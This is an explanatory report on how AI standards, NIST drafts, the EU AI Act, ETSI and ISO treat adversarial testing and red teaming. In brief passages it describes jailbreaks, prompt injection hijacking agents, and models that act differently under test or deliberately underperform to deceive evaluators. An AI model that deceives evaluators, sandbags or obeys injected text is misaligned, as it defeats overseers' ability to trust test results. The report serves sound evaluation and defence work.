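# Adversarial testing in AI standards and evaluation frameworks

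## Standards, conformity and security claims

In adversarial testing, people or programs evaluate a system by trying to make it fail. Security engineers have long tested software this way, and AI developers and governments now do the same with chatbots, image classifiers and AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions through software tools). Standards bodies and government agencies are writing documents on how to test AI, but many of the tests they describe involve no attacker. An examiner gives the system a fixed set of questions, scores the answers and reports a percentage. That percentage is evidence about how the system performs in ordinary use, but not necessarily about how it performs when somebody is trying to break it.

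### The documents and who writes them

A standard, in the definition that Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, takes from the international guide ISO/IEC Guide 2, is a consensus document that a recognised body has approved and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Plenty of influential guidance on AI testing falls outside this definition, because an agency published it without taking it through a standards committee. Five bodies matter most here:

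- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, does research on measurement and publishes voluntary guidance.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, tests AI models and writes guidance on testing them.
- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the subcommittee through which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly write AI standards for all sectors.
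- CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards organisations, writes the European standards that support the EU's AI Act.
- ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, writes standards for information technology, including some on the security of AI.

An evaluation framework, which is looser than a standard, is a structured method for deciding what to test, how to test it and how to report the result. A current example is NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, an August 2026 draft with four stages that lead to an assessment designed for an organisation's needs.

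A benchmark is narrower, consisting of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced CAISI's draft guidance on running benchmarks automatically. CAISI recommends automated benchmarks especially to evaluators short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they cannot meet every objective. One problem is that people claim more than the benchmark measured. NIST gives the example of a claim about mathematical reasoning based on a score for answering maths problems.

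### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) overlap in everyday speech. A table in NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), the July outline of a text that NIST plans to offer to the international committees, distinguishes them. Evaluation, the broadest term, means using a documented method to find out whether, or how far, something meets a defined set of criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Verification checks a system against the specification its builders worked from. Validation checks that the system serves the use its owner has in mind, so the evaluator must know who the owner is.

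Suppliers and customers check different things. For example, a bank might order an AI assistant to answer customers' letters. The supplier verifies that the assistant handles the five languages in the contract, and the bank validates that its staff can settle complaints with it. If the contract specifies the wrong requirements, an assistant that meets them will pass the supplier's check but fail the bank's.

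NIST's table lists testing as one of many methods of evaluation and defines it strictly: a test determines measurable characteristics by a "specified, repeatable, measurable, achievable, and relevant procedure". NIST's examples include scoring a system on how many inputs from a given dataset it answers in the canonical way, and sending it many queries at once to see how it performs under load. Interviewing users can be evaluation without being testing. On a literal reading, the same can be true of much security work, because an attacker who drops a failing method and invents a new one is not following a procedure specified in advance.

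Documents define verification and validation differently. NIST took its definitions from ISO 9000, the quality management vocabulary. In the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), verification concerns whether claims about past events or results are true, and validation concerns whether claims about a future use are plausible. This report uses NIST's definitions.

ISO/IEC 17000 also defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The provider, a buyer or an independent body can carry out the assessment, but ISO's *conformity assessment* page reserves the word "certification" for written assurance from an independent body. A specified requirement is a need or expectation "that is stated", so if nobody stated that the bank's assistant must keep customers' records from a stranger who asks cleverly, an assessor can correctly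 find full conformity without learning whether the assistant would disclose them.

A standard could also set a general requirement, such as that the system be secure. The assessor then has to turn this into something checkable, and can get that wrong. NIST warns of organisations that treat the security of a model as the security of the whole system. Their findings leave out the infrastructure around the model, so they do not reflect how secure the system is.

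### Three jobs under one name

"Evaluating a standard" can mean three different jobs. Suppose a standard requires AI agents to ask the user for confirmation before every payment.

Conformity testing examines a product, for example by checking whether one agent asks as required. The value of the result depends on how thorough the assessor is. There is a discouraging precedent in the equipment that runs factories and power grids. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, a 2023 study, found flaws in certified products that the standards should have caught. It also reported that many certification processes confirm that a security feature is present without examining how robust it is.

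Instead of testing products, a reviewer might ask whether an insecure product could conform to the standard. For example, if a standard requires only that an agent ask for confirmation before making a payment, an agent that asks but displays the wrong payee still conforms. *A2ABreak* (2026) examines this question for A2A, a protocol through which AI agents communicate. It assumes that all parties follow every normative statement, enable every optional safeguard and implement everything correctly. Any attack that still succeeds under these assumptions therefore exposes a defect in the specification.

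Vague wording in a standard can also allow inadequate audits. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) compares ASB 018, a standard for auditing software that interprets DNA evidence, with five public audit reports. It finds many gaps between the standard's intended outcomes and the audits it allows, partly because of vague language and undefined key concepts. Because the paper covers only one forensic standard and five reports, it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

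Finally, an economist might ask about the standard's effect on the world, such as whether thefts through agents fall once firms adopt it. Lane proposes measuring this with the methods of programme evaluation, using a comparison group and controlling for whatever else changed in the meantime, and expressly separates it from evaluations of AI systems. The standard may have little effect even when its text is sound and every tested product conforms, perhaps because few firms have heard of it.

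### Average failure and worst failure

A security claim states that a system resists a given class of attacker, and a threat model defines that class. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) build the threat model from the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue for writing it down partly so that experiments can test the claim. Without a threat model, either no experiment could contradict the claim or almost any would, since an attacker with no limits could simply alter the model's internal parameters. An attack outside the threat model does not refute the claim. If a developer claims resistance to input changes up to a certain size, an attack that needs larger changes may still be worth knowing about. Carlini and colleagues also say that defenders should assume the attacker understands how the defence works, and should keep secret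 only things that are easy to replace, as cryptographers do with keys.

A threat model for testing also needs an attack budget: the time, money, skill, access and number of attempts the attacker has. With that in hand, the difference between an ordinary test result and a security claim fits in two formulas. Write $F(x)=1$ if the system fails on input $x$ and $F(x)=0$ if it does not, and let $D$ be the distribution of inputs in ordinary use. Ordinary testing estimates the average failure rate,

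$$p=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[F(x)],$$

usually as the share of failures in a sample from $D$. Now let $A(B)$ be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits and that cost no more than the budget $B$. A security claim concerns

$$p_{\mathrm{adv}}(B)=\max_{a\in A(B)}\Pr(\text{the system fails under attack }a).$$

The second formula does not contain the distribution $D$. The attacker chooses the input, so how rarely it occurs in ordinary use no longer matters.

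Suppose an assistant fails on every message of one rare kind, which makes up 1 in 10,000 ordinary messages, and on no others. An examiner who sends 1,000 ordinary messages has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. An examiner who sends a million will see about a hundred and can estimate the 0.01% failure rate precisely. Both have tested properly, but an attacker who works out what the rare kind looks like can make the assistant fail every time. The failure rate on ordinary messages, $p$, is 0.0001, while the failure rate under attack, $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$, is 1. More ordinary testing would only make the estimate of $p$ more precise.

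A second assistant might fail on 1 in 100 messages purely at random, so that no attacker can trigger the failure deliberately. In an ordinary test it looks a hundred times worse than the first. But an attacker with a single attempt has only a 1% chance of success against it, while the first is certain to fail. With 300 attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once against the second assistant rises to about 95%. A security claim is therefore close to meaningless unless it states how many attempts the attacker gets.

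For language models, a developer probably cannot make the stronger claim that no input will make the system fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), cites a theoretical finding that if a model has any probability of an undesired behaviour, some prompt can trigger it. With an unlimited attack budget, $p_{\mathrm{adv}}$ would therefore be high for both carefully and carelessly built products, though they differ in how much effort an attack takes. Vassilev and colleagues argue that adversarial testing remains useful because it can close off many routes and make a successful attack take more effort than would-be attackers will spend.

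Better statistics do not make benchmark accuracy a measure of security. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (generalized accuracy). This distinction is useful, and evaluators often blur it. But both measures are averages, and a confidence interval around either accounts for sampling error but not for an attacker who chooses inputs to make the system fail.

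The worst case is also much harder to measure. An examiner can estimate an average from a few hundred or a few thousand samples, as Carlini and colleagues point out, whereas no such sampling will find a maximum. They give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion: a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it. What examiners do in practice is pick a particular attacker and see how far that attacker gets. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put symbols to the difficulty. Their true adversarial risk $L$ is the average, over ordinary inputs, of the worst loss that an attacker could cause by altering each input within a fixed distance. The reported figure $\hat{L}(f)$ is the loss that one chosen attacker $f$ manages to cause. No attacker can beat the worst case, so

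$$\hat{L}(f)\le L,$$

and they name the difference, $L-\hat{L}(f)$, the system's obscurity to that attacker. A low $\hat{L}(f)$ may mean a strong system or a weak attacker, and the number alone does not reveal which. One success within the threat model refutes a claim of complete resistance. A failed attack proves little until one knows how good the attacker was.

For some parts of a system, a proof can remove the need to search for the worst output. *AgentCrypt* (2025) treats the language model inside an agent as if an adversary controlled the random choices behind its output, and argues that fixed checks around the model still enforce the security definition, whatever the model outputs. This argument covers only what the checks can enforce, however, and an agent may do plenty of harm that no such check describes.

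Averages remain suitable for many purposes. A bank that wants to know how often its assistant misreads a letter should sample letters. *NLG Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar distinction: a representative sample is enough to evaluate performance, but safety evaluation has to look for misbehaviour everywhere. When rare failures are catastrophic, averages can mislead even without an attacker. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites nuclear regulators, who require redundancy and several layers of defence rather than judging a plant by its expected outcome. A rare reactor accident stays rare, though, because no attacker is searching for the weak point.

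### Who the adversary is

A test score predicts failures in use only if the test inputs resemble the inputs in use, the developer did not fit the system to the test inputs, and the system behaves the same in testing and in use. Different adversaries violate different conditions, and an adversary need not be a criminal hacker.

An outside attacker breaks the resemblance by choosing inputs that rarely occur in $D$. Adding some attacks to the test only partly solves this problem. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agent security use a fixed attack strategy, while real attackers watch how the agent behaves and adjust. Defences typically do worse when the evaluator first lets the attacker query the defended system and refine the attack.

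A developer games a test by fitting the system to its questions. If a benchmark's questions enter the training data, the score rises, but the ability it is meant to measure may not improve. This can happen by accident because developers collect training data from the internet, where public benchmarks circulate. *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS, July 2026) describes NIST's AITE programme, which withholds its test data from models before testing to prevent this.

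The third adversary is the model itself, if it behaves differently under test than in use. $F$ then depends on both the input and whether the model classifies the situation as a test. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* suggests that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. That seems too strong, because a safe model also passes. It is safer to infer that a pass does little to distinguish a safe model from a deceptively aligned one.

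A safeguard against one of these adversaries may be useless against another. Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train on them, but it does nothing about an outside attacker, who does not need the questions, and little about a model that can recognise a test from its general form.

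## What current AI frameworks say about attackers

NIST's general guidance on testing AI systems mostly leaves the subject of attackers to other documents. Its security publications describe attackers at length but set no pass-or-fail tests for products. European law requires developers of the largest models to test them adversarially, but those developers largely decide who the simulated attacker is and how hard that attacker tries. Several of these texts are still drafts.

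### NIST's general testing frameworks

NIST's *Outline* (2025) describes a future standard that would help organisations decide what to evaluate and how. It lists security among the typical concerns, alongside functional safety, privacy, quality and performance. A separate entry covers abuse or misuse, meaning the use of a system outside its intended purpose to deliberately cause harm. NIST therefore considers hostile people, but does not describe them or require a threat model. An organisation would have to supply its own threat model when it sets its requirements.

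NIST leaves specific methods to a catalogue in an appendix, which it calls "necessarily incomplete", because it considers the field too unsettled to standardise them. Each entry would give a method's inputs, outputs, strengths and weaknesses, and the situations it suits. An entry on red teaming could help an evaluator decide whether to use it but would not require anyone to do so. NIST also observes that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with other uses, both within AI and in other fields, and it wants to avoid the inconsistency. This matters to buyers because a supplier could meet a contract that merely requires red teaming with either an afternoon of staff typing in difficult questions or a month's work by a hired team.

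The outline is more useful on what evaluators may claim. NIST warns against presenting a test of the model as a test of the whole system, and wants reports to state what the evaluators could and could not measure, how far the results generalise and why they chose their methods. It also treats results as valid only for a limited time, because a system's surroundings change and some systems change too, for instance by continuing to learn. NIST does not list a further security reason for retesting, which is that someone may discover a better attack even when the system and its surroundings have not changed.

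NIST collected comments on the outline of its testing standard until September 2025. The standard was still an outline when NIST updated its project page on 30 July 2026, although a companion text on documenting models and datasets had reached a public draft. The stated scope still left out specific methods. Once NIST has a full draft, it will send it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. NIST expects to have no more influence after that than any other contributor, so the committees could add or remove a requirement for attack testing.

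NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft on automated benchmarks, has a narrower subject. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST published it as an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to the introduction, quoted in a comment letter from Princeton University, the draft focuses on measuring capabilities, although many of its practices also apply to other properties such as robustness. CAISI expects to write further guidelines for other types of evaluation.

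An automated benchmark can contain attacks. Vassilev and colleagues list several that do, including JailbreakBench and HarmBench, which test whether a model gives in to attempts to override its safety training, and AgentDojo, which tests whether text returned by an agent's tools can hijack the agent. Good benchmarking practice makes such scores more reliable, but the scores need careful reading. Suppose a benchmark stores attacks $a_1,\dots,a_n$, all of them within the threat model and the budget $B$, and let $s_i$ be the probability that the system fails under attack $a_i$. Then

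$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\;\le\;\max_i s_i\;\le\;p_{\mathrm{adv}}(B).$$

A benchmark usually estimates the average success rate across attacks, while a security claim concerns the success rate of the best attack available. If three of 100 stored attacks always work and the other 97 never do, the reported attack success rate is 3%, but an attacker who knows which three work will succeed every time.

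Other guidance explicitly excludes attackers. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July that puts "red-team" testing out of scope, including automated forms such as tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The document also excludes the interpretation of results and the evaluation of agents, referring readers to AI 800-2 and other guidance for the latter. An evaluator who follows it may well measure capability soundly, but would have no basis in the document for a security claim.

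NIST's newest framework, AI 200-2, is the most flexible of the group. NIST uses the name TEVV-Athlon both for the framework and for the assessment that an organisation builds with it. In such an assessment, Events and Tools test the AI system and produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, gives the four stages:

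1. Articulate and organize: the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
2. Define and construct: it decides what to measure and builds the assessment.
3. Apply and measure: it runs the assessment and collects the data.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: it interprets the results so that they can support a decision.

A bank's objective might be to find out whether its assistant discloses customers' records. It could build one Event in which staff write ordinary letters and another in which hired testers try to extract a record, score the transcripts with a Tool, and gather the results under a Block for confidentiality. The framework, as NIST summarises it, allows for the hired testers, but neither the abstract nor the announcement mentions an attacker, and the organisation's own objectives determine what is tested. A second bank could leave the testers out and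 still complete a TEVV-Athlon. A buyer therefore can't treat a supplier's use of the framework as support for a security claim without knowing which Events the supplier chose.

In its earlier pilot of ARIA, a programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI, NIST gave attack testing a more definite role by treating red teaming as a level of testing separate from model testing.

The TEVV-Athlon draft does address developers who fit a system to its test. According to Marks, it cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target, and warns that a system optimised for a benchmark may do worse in the real world. NIST recommends several complementary methods and some real-world testing. These are sensible precautions against inflated scores, but neither a benchmark nor a field trial with cooperative customers includes attackers. NIST accepted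 comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

### NIST's documents on attacks

NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks, is a finished publication and NIST's most detailed text on attackers. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge. For generative AI, the attacker's main goals are to make a system unavailable, corrupt its behaviour, extract private information and misuse the system. An evaluator could build most of a threat model from these headings, but they don't include the attack budget.

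The taxonomy is voluntary, and it sets no acceptable level of risk. Vassilev and colleagues also deliberately do not address how organisations should decide whether to develop or use a system, given known attacks. No product can conform to the taxonomy as it might to a list of requirements.

The taxonomy does, however, contain the clearest recommendation on evaluation in any of these NIST texts. Vassilev and colleagues write that a defence must work against unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, so researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it. This is difficult and slow, so many researchers do it poorly, and defences that look very powerful at first soon fail against new types of attack.

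This advice comes close to recommending an adaptive attacker, but it is meant for researchers with a new defence rather than assessors with a finished product. It also relies on researchers to attack their own work, and they have a strong incentive to stop early. It sets no minimum effort by which an outsider could tell a serious attempt from a token one.

Vassilev and colleagues also recommend evaluating a defence's effects on different attributes together. Systems optimised only for accuracy tend to be less robust to attack, and making them more robust can reduce their accuracy or fairness. For example, a bank's assistant that refuses to answer any letter is very secure but useless. If a new defence lowers both the attack success rate and accuracy, an organisation has to decide how much accuracy to give up for security. Reports of an attack success rate should therefore include the system's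 ordinary performance, measured with the same defences switched on.

Several results in the taxonomy limit what any test could establish. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a model err, is equivalent to classifying them robustly, so adding a detector does not avoid the difficulty of making a model robust. They also cite a result that no model-based detector can prevent every impermissible output. Formal verification, which proves properties of a system mathematically, might give firmer guarantees, but researchers have yet to make it practical for today's large models.

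Given these limits, Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers of applications exposed to untrusted text may want to assume that prompt injection is possible. Designers can divide the work among models with different permissions, or let a model handle untrusted data only through a narrow interface. Evaluators therefore need to test whether an attacker can take over the model and, if so, what the attacker can then do with it. For example, a hijacked bank assistant cannot disclose other customers' files if it has no access to them.

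The evaluator also has to test the version that people will use, because a security claim based on the original model does not carry over to a compressed copy. Companies often compress a model by storing its internal numbers at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run. The copy inherits the original's weaknesses and can acquire new ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a model that seemed benign at full precision became harmful after compression.

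In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST presents the proof as support for a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update AI systems. Under this model, the test before release is the first of many. That is a good argument for retesting, but it does not settle what each round should contain.

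The Cyber AI Profile approaches attackers from the side of the organisation. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, apply NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Their draft has three focus areas:

- "Secure" concerns the security of an organisation's own AI systems.
- "Defend" concerns the use of AI to improve its cyber defences.
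- "Thwart" concerns resilience against attackers who themselves use AI.

The Profile therefore covers attackers from the start. It sorts its guidance by the framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The framework's outcomes include identifying and recording threats, and using security tests and exercises to find improvements. These outcomes describe a well-run organisation. A company that achieves them can claim to manage its cyber risks sensibly, but it would need separate evidence to claim that its assistant resists a particular attacker.

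This document is also at an early stage. Megas and colleagues issued it as a preliminary draft in December 2025, with comments open until 30 January 2026. NIST planned to publish an initial public draft during 2026. In mid-2026 the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, listed the document's status as "Reviewing Comments".

Some evaluators build their own attack tests from this kind of guidance. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 as a source of red-team objectives and acceptance criteria, because it names risks such as prompt injection and leaks of sensitive data. The review also says that conforming to established frameworks gives a defensible basis for showing compliance and due diligence. That may well be right in law or management, but due diligence concerns the care a company took, and a careful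 company can still ship a system that a moderately skilled attacker can break.

### European law

The EU's AI Act separates accidents from attacks. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Article 15(5) requires them to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, developers must have measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

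Article 15(5) describes the attacker only in outline. It specifies no level of skill, budget or number of attempts, and requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also fits chatbots poorly. A bank customer who talks the assistant into revealing somebody else's balance is authorised to use the assistant but not to see that balance. The article's list of attacks suggests that it covers this case, because any user can send an input designed to cause a mistake, but the wording leaves room for argument.

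Article 15(5) requires resilience to attack but prescribes no test for it. Under the Act's general testing rule for high-risk systems, in Article 9, developers test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they define in advance. This suits ordinary performance tests. It could also suit attack tests if the developer set a maximum attack success rate for a stated attacker and budget, but the Act does not require such a threshold. Two developers could therefore both declare conformity with Article 15(5) after testing against very different attackers.

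CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is preparing a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, prEN 18282, which is supposed to fill this gap. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, systems that conform to the standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A weak test in the standard could therefore become legally sufficient.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

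Article 55, by contrast, already applies. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The obligation took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

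This is the clearest legal requirement for attack testing in any of these texts. The testing is meant to identify and mitigate systemic risks, and the Act sets no maximum attack success rate. A provider that complies can claim to have looked for dangerous failures and recorded the search, but the quality of the search depends on the testers. Article 55 also refers to testing "the model", so NIST's warning applies. The results may be of little use for judging an agent that somebody else builds on the model, with tools and permissions that the provider never saw.

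Independent experts drew up the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Providers can choose to sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which covers models with systemic risk, treats people who might steal a model separately from people who might misuse it. Signatories must define a security goal that specifies which actors they intend to keep from stealing the model, including outsiders and insiders. To guard against misuse, they must also make safety measures sufficiently robust "under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and hostile retraining.

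The code lists red teaming as one of several suitable evaluation methods, along with benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Where misuse is part of the risk, evaluators must put as much effort into drawing out a model's abilities as realistic misusers could. This is close to an attack budget, although each signatory works out the amount. The code also requires evaluators to reduce the risk that a model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming. It therefore covers cases where the model itself is the adversary, which the NIST testing drafts do not mention in their stated aims.

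A signatory that follows the code carefully could support a fairly specific claim, such as that its safeguards held against testers with certain skills, access and time. But the code does not set standard levels for these, so two signatories' results may not be comparable.

### ETSI and the international standards

ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. ETSI finished it in December 2025, building on an earlier technical specification and a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. ETSI follows the standards convention of using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

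ETSI says that developers and operators *shall* analyse the threats to their systems. Their threat modelling *should* cover attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned data and attempts to reconstruct the training data from a model's answers, and they *should* review it regularly. Developers *shall* test what they release as part of a security assessment, and operators *shall* test before deployment. Both *should* use independent testers with relevant skills, who are the most likely to adapt their attacks, but ETSI doesn't expressly require adaptation or set a budget for testing. Conformity therefore shows that the developer considered threats and ran security tests, but a buyer has to read the testers' report to learn how hard they tried.

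ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard from SC 42, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which it controls its use of AI. Independent bodies can certify a company against the standard. It includes controls on verifying and validating AI systems, but it does not describe a particular attacker or prescribe an attack test. A certificate is evidence that the company has a working process for managing AI risks. It does not prove that a product is secure, though suppliers may be tempted to present it that way.

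The international work on attack testing belongs to another series, ISO/IEC 42119, which covers AI testing. NIST's March 2026 slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape*, list the series among the projects NIST contributes to and show that two of its parts concern red teaming. SC 42 develops the series jointly with the software testing committee. The slides also list ISO/IEC 27090, on AI system security, from the information security committee, and ISO/IEC 42007, on conformity assessment schemes. Three different groups of experts are thus responsible for attack methods, knowledge of threats and certification rules.

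In the same slides, NIST ranks topics by how ready they are for standardisation. It places security and the methods and metrics of TEVV in the top group, as urgently needed and ready. Conformity assessment and evaluation datasets are in the next group, which needs more scientific work first. The top ranking for TEVV methods is hard to reconcile with the 2025 outline, where NIST considered the field too fast-moving for a standard on specific methods. Perhaps "ready" refers more to shared concepts than to detailed procedures. If the ranking is right, committees may agree on how to attack an AI system well before they agree on how to certify the result.

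None of the provisions described here expressly requires adaptive testing, which in the table means that the tester studies the defence and changes method in response. Red teamers often do this, but a provision that calls only for red teaming or adversarial testing does not guarantee it.

| Document | Status | Attacker named | Adaptive testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, TEVV outline | Outline, July 2025; still an outline on 30 July 2026 | No; lists security and deliberate misuse as concerns | Absent |
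| NIST, AI 800-2 | Initial public draft, January 2026; comments closed 31 March | Not in its stated scope | Absent; covers automated benchmarks |
| NAAIMES, best-practice document | Published July 2026 | Attack testing excluded | Absent; out of scope |
| NIST, AI 200-2 (TEVV-Athlon) | Initial public draft, August 2026; comments closed 6 October | Not in the abstract | Left to the organisation's objectives |
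| Vassilev and colleagues, AI 100-2 | Final, March 2025 | Yes, by goal, capability and knowledge | Recommended in substance for new defences |
| Megas and colleagues, Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025; comments closed 30 January 2026 | Yes, including attackers who use AI | Not specified; the underlying framework includes security tests |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, "unauthorised third parties" | Absent; requires resilience |
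| AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | No particular attacker | Adversarial testing required; adaptation not specified |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Published July 2025; voluntary | Yes; signatories specify whom they guard against | Red teaming offered as one method; adaptation not specified |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published; dated December 2025 | Yes, through types of attack | Security testing required, independent testers recommended; adaptation not specified |
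| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | No | Absent |
| ISO/IEC 42119, red-teaming parts | Listed as SC 42 projects in March 2026 | Implied by their subject | Red teaming is their subject |

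## How conformity testing and red-team assessment differ

A supplier who wants to show that an AI assistant is secure can take it to an accredited laboratory or hire a red team. Both send the assistant inputs and study its outputs, but the laboratory checks whether it meets a requirement, while the red team tries to achieve something an attacker would want. Their reports therefore support different claims, even when neither finds a problem.

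### From requirement to certificate

Conformity testing begins with a requirement in a standard, for which someone must write a test method. Suppose a standard requires a bank's assistant to check the customer's identity when a conversation opens, and again after a set time. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security; Part 3* (2025), a specification on assessing vulnerabilities, uses a similar requirement as an example. It breaks the test into the starting conditions, the event that triggers the check and the behaviour that must follow. For the bank, the test would start with a customer the assistant has not identified, the trigger would be the opening of a conversation or the end of the set time, and the assistant would then have to obtain proof of identity.

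A laboratory runs the test. An accreditation body has normally checked the laboratory's competence, usually against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Under ETSI's convention, the verdict is pass, fail or sometimes "indeterminate", for example when information is missing or the test environment interferes with the test. A certification body reviews the results and, if the product has met every requirement, issues a certificate that identifies the product and the standard.

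Conformity testing works only for requirements that a laboratory can test. ETSI therefore asks standards writers to make each requirement unambiguous and to make it obvious how compliance can be demonstrated. It acknowledges that this approach is poorly suited to testing whether a product is "secure", because the answer depends on who the attacker is and where the product is deployed. A committee that follows the advice may therefore write requirements for security features, such as an identity check, but none for the outcome those features are meant to achieve.

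### From goal to retest

A red team at the same bank might start with the goal of learning another customer's balance. Before testing begins, the bank and the team agree on rules of engagement. These would probably cover the headings that ETSI takes from a catalogue of security controls: which systems are in scope, how often to test, the permitted hours, the excluded types of attack, whom to contact and how to report findings to the people who can fix the problems. The bank also decides whether the testers may see the system's internal workings ("clear box") or only what an outsider sees ("opaque box").

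After that, the testers choose their own methods. If the identity check withstands their attacks, they can look for a way around it. ETSI distinguishes vulnerability testing, which looks for known weaknesses without exploiting them, from penetration testing, the older security term for an authorised attack on a computer system. A penetration tester exploits the weaknesses to see how far an attacker could get and which data or business processes would be affected.

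The team then reports what it achieved and under what conditions. The bank decides what to repair first, and the testers return to check whether the repairs work. Replaying the successful attack shows only whether the bank has blocked that one attack, so a useful retest also gives the testers time to look for variations.

| | Conformity testing | Red-team assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inputs | The author of the test method, in advance | The testers, as they go along |
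| Coverage | The stated requirements and nothing else | Whatever the testers think worth trying within the rules |
| Repeatability | High: a second laboratory should reach the same verdict | Low for the search, higher for an attack once recorded |
| What a pass means | The product met the requirements under the test conditions | This team did not reach the goal within its attack budget |
| How long the result lasts | Formally until the certificate expires or lapses | Until the system changes or somebody finds a better attack |

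Respondents to public consultations dispute the repeatability of red-team assessment. Two competent red teams may well find different problems because they think of different attacks, but once a team has recorded an attack, anyone with the same access can try it again. An attack on a language model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the team should report how often it worked.

That randomness also occurs in ordinary software, which has always had failures that are hard to reproduce, as Spring and Bawa point out in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA. One such flaw, in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, let operations run in the wrong order and led to several deaths in 1986. Spring and Bawa conclude that AI red teaming belongs within established software testing and needs no parallel system. They also define it as a third-party evaluation, which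 would exclude testing by a developer's own staff, although many developers call that red teaming too.

The last row of the table matters most to a buyer with an old certificate. ETSI warns that people refine and share attacks over time, which lowers the expertise or equipment an attacker needs. A system that resisted a highly capable attacker on release may later resist only a basic one, but the certificate's expiry date stays the same.

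### Why one success outweighs many failures

One successful attack refutes a security claim if the attack falls within the stated threat model and budget. ETSI expects a penetration test with unlimited time and access to break or bypass at least one security function. Success in such a test therefore refutes only the claim that a system can resist an attacker without limits, which no careful supplier would make.

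Failed attacks are much harder to interpret, because their value depends on how likely the testers were to succeed if a weakness existed. Let $h$ be the probability, before the test, that some attack within the budget works. Let $d$ be the probability that the red team finds such an attack if there is one. By Bayes' rule, after the team has tried and failed, the probability that a working attack exists is

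$$h'=\frac{h(1-d)}{1-hd}.$$

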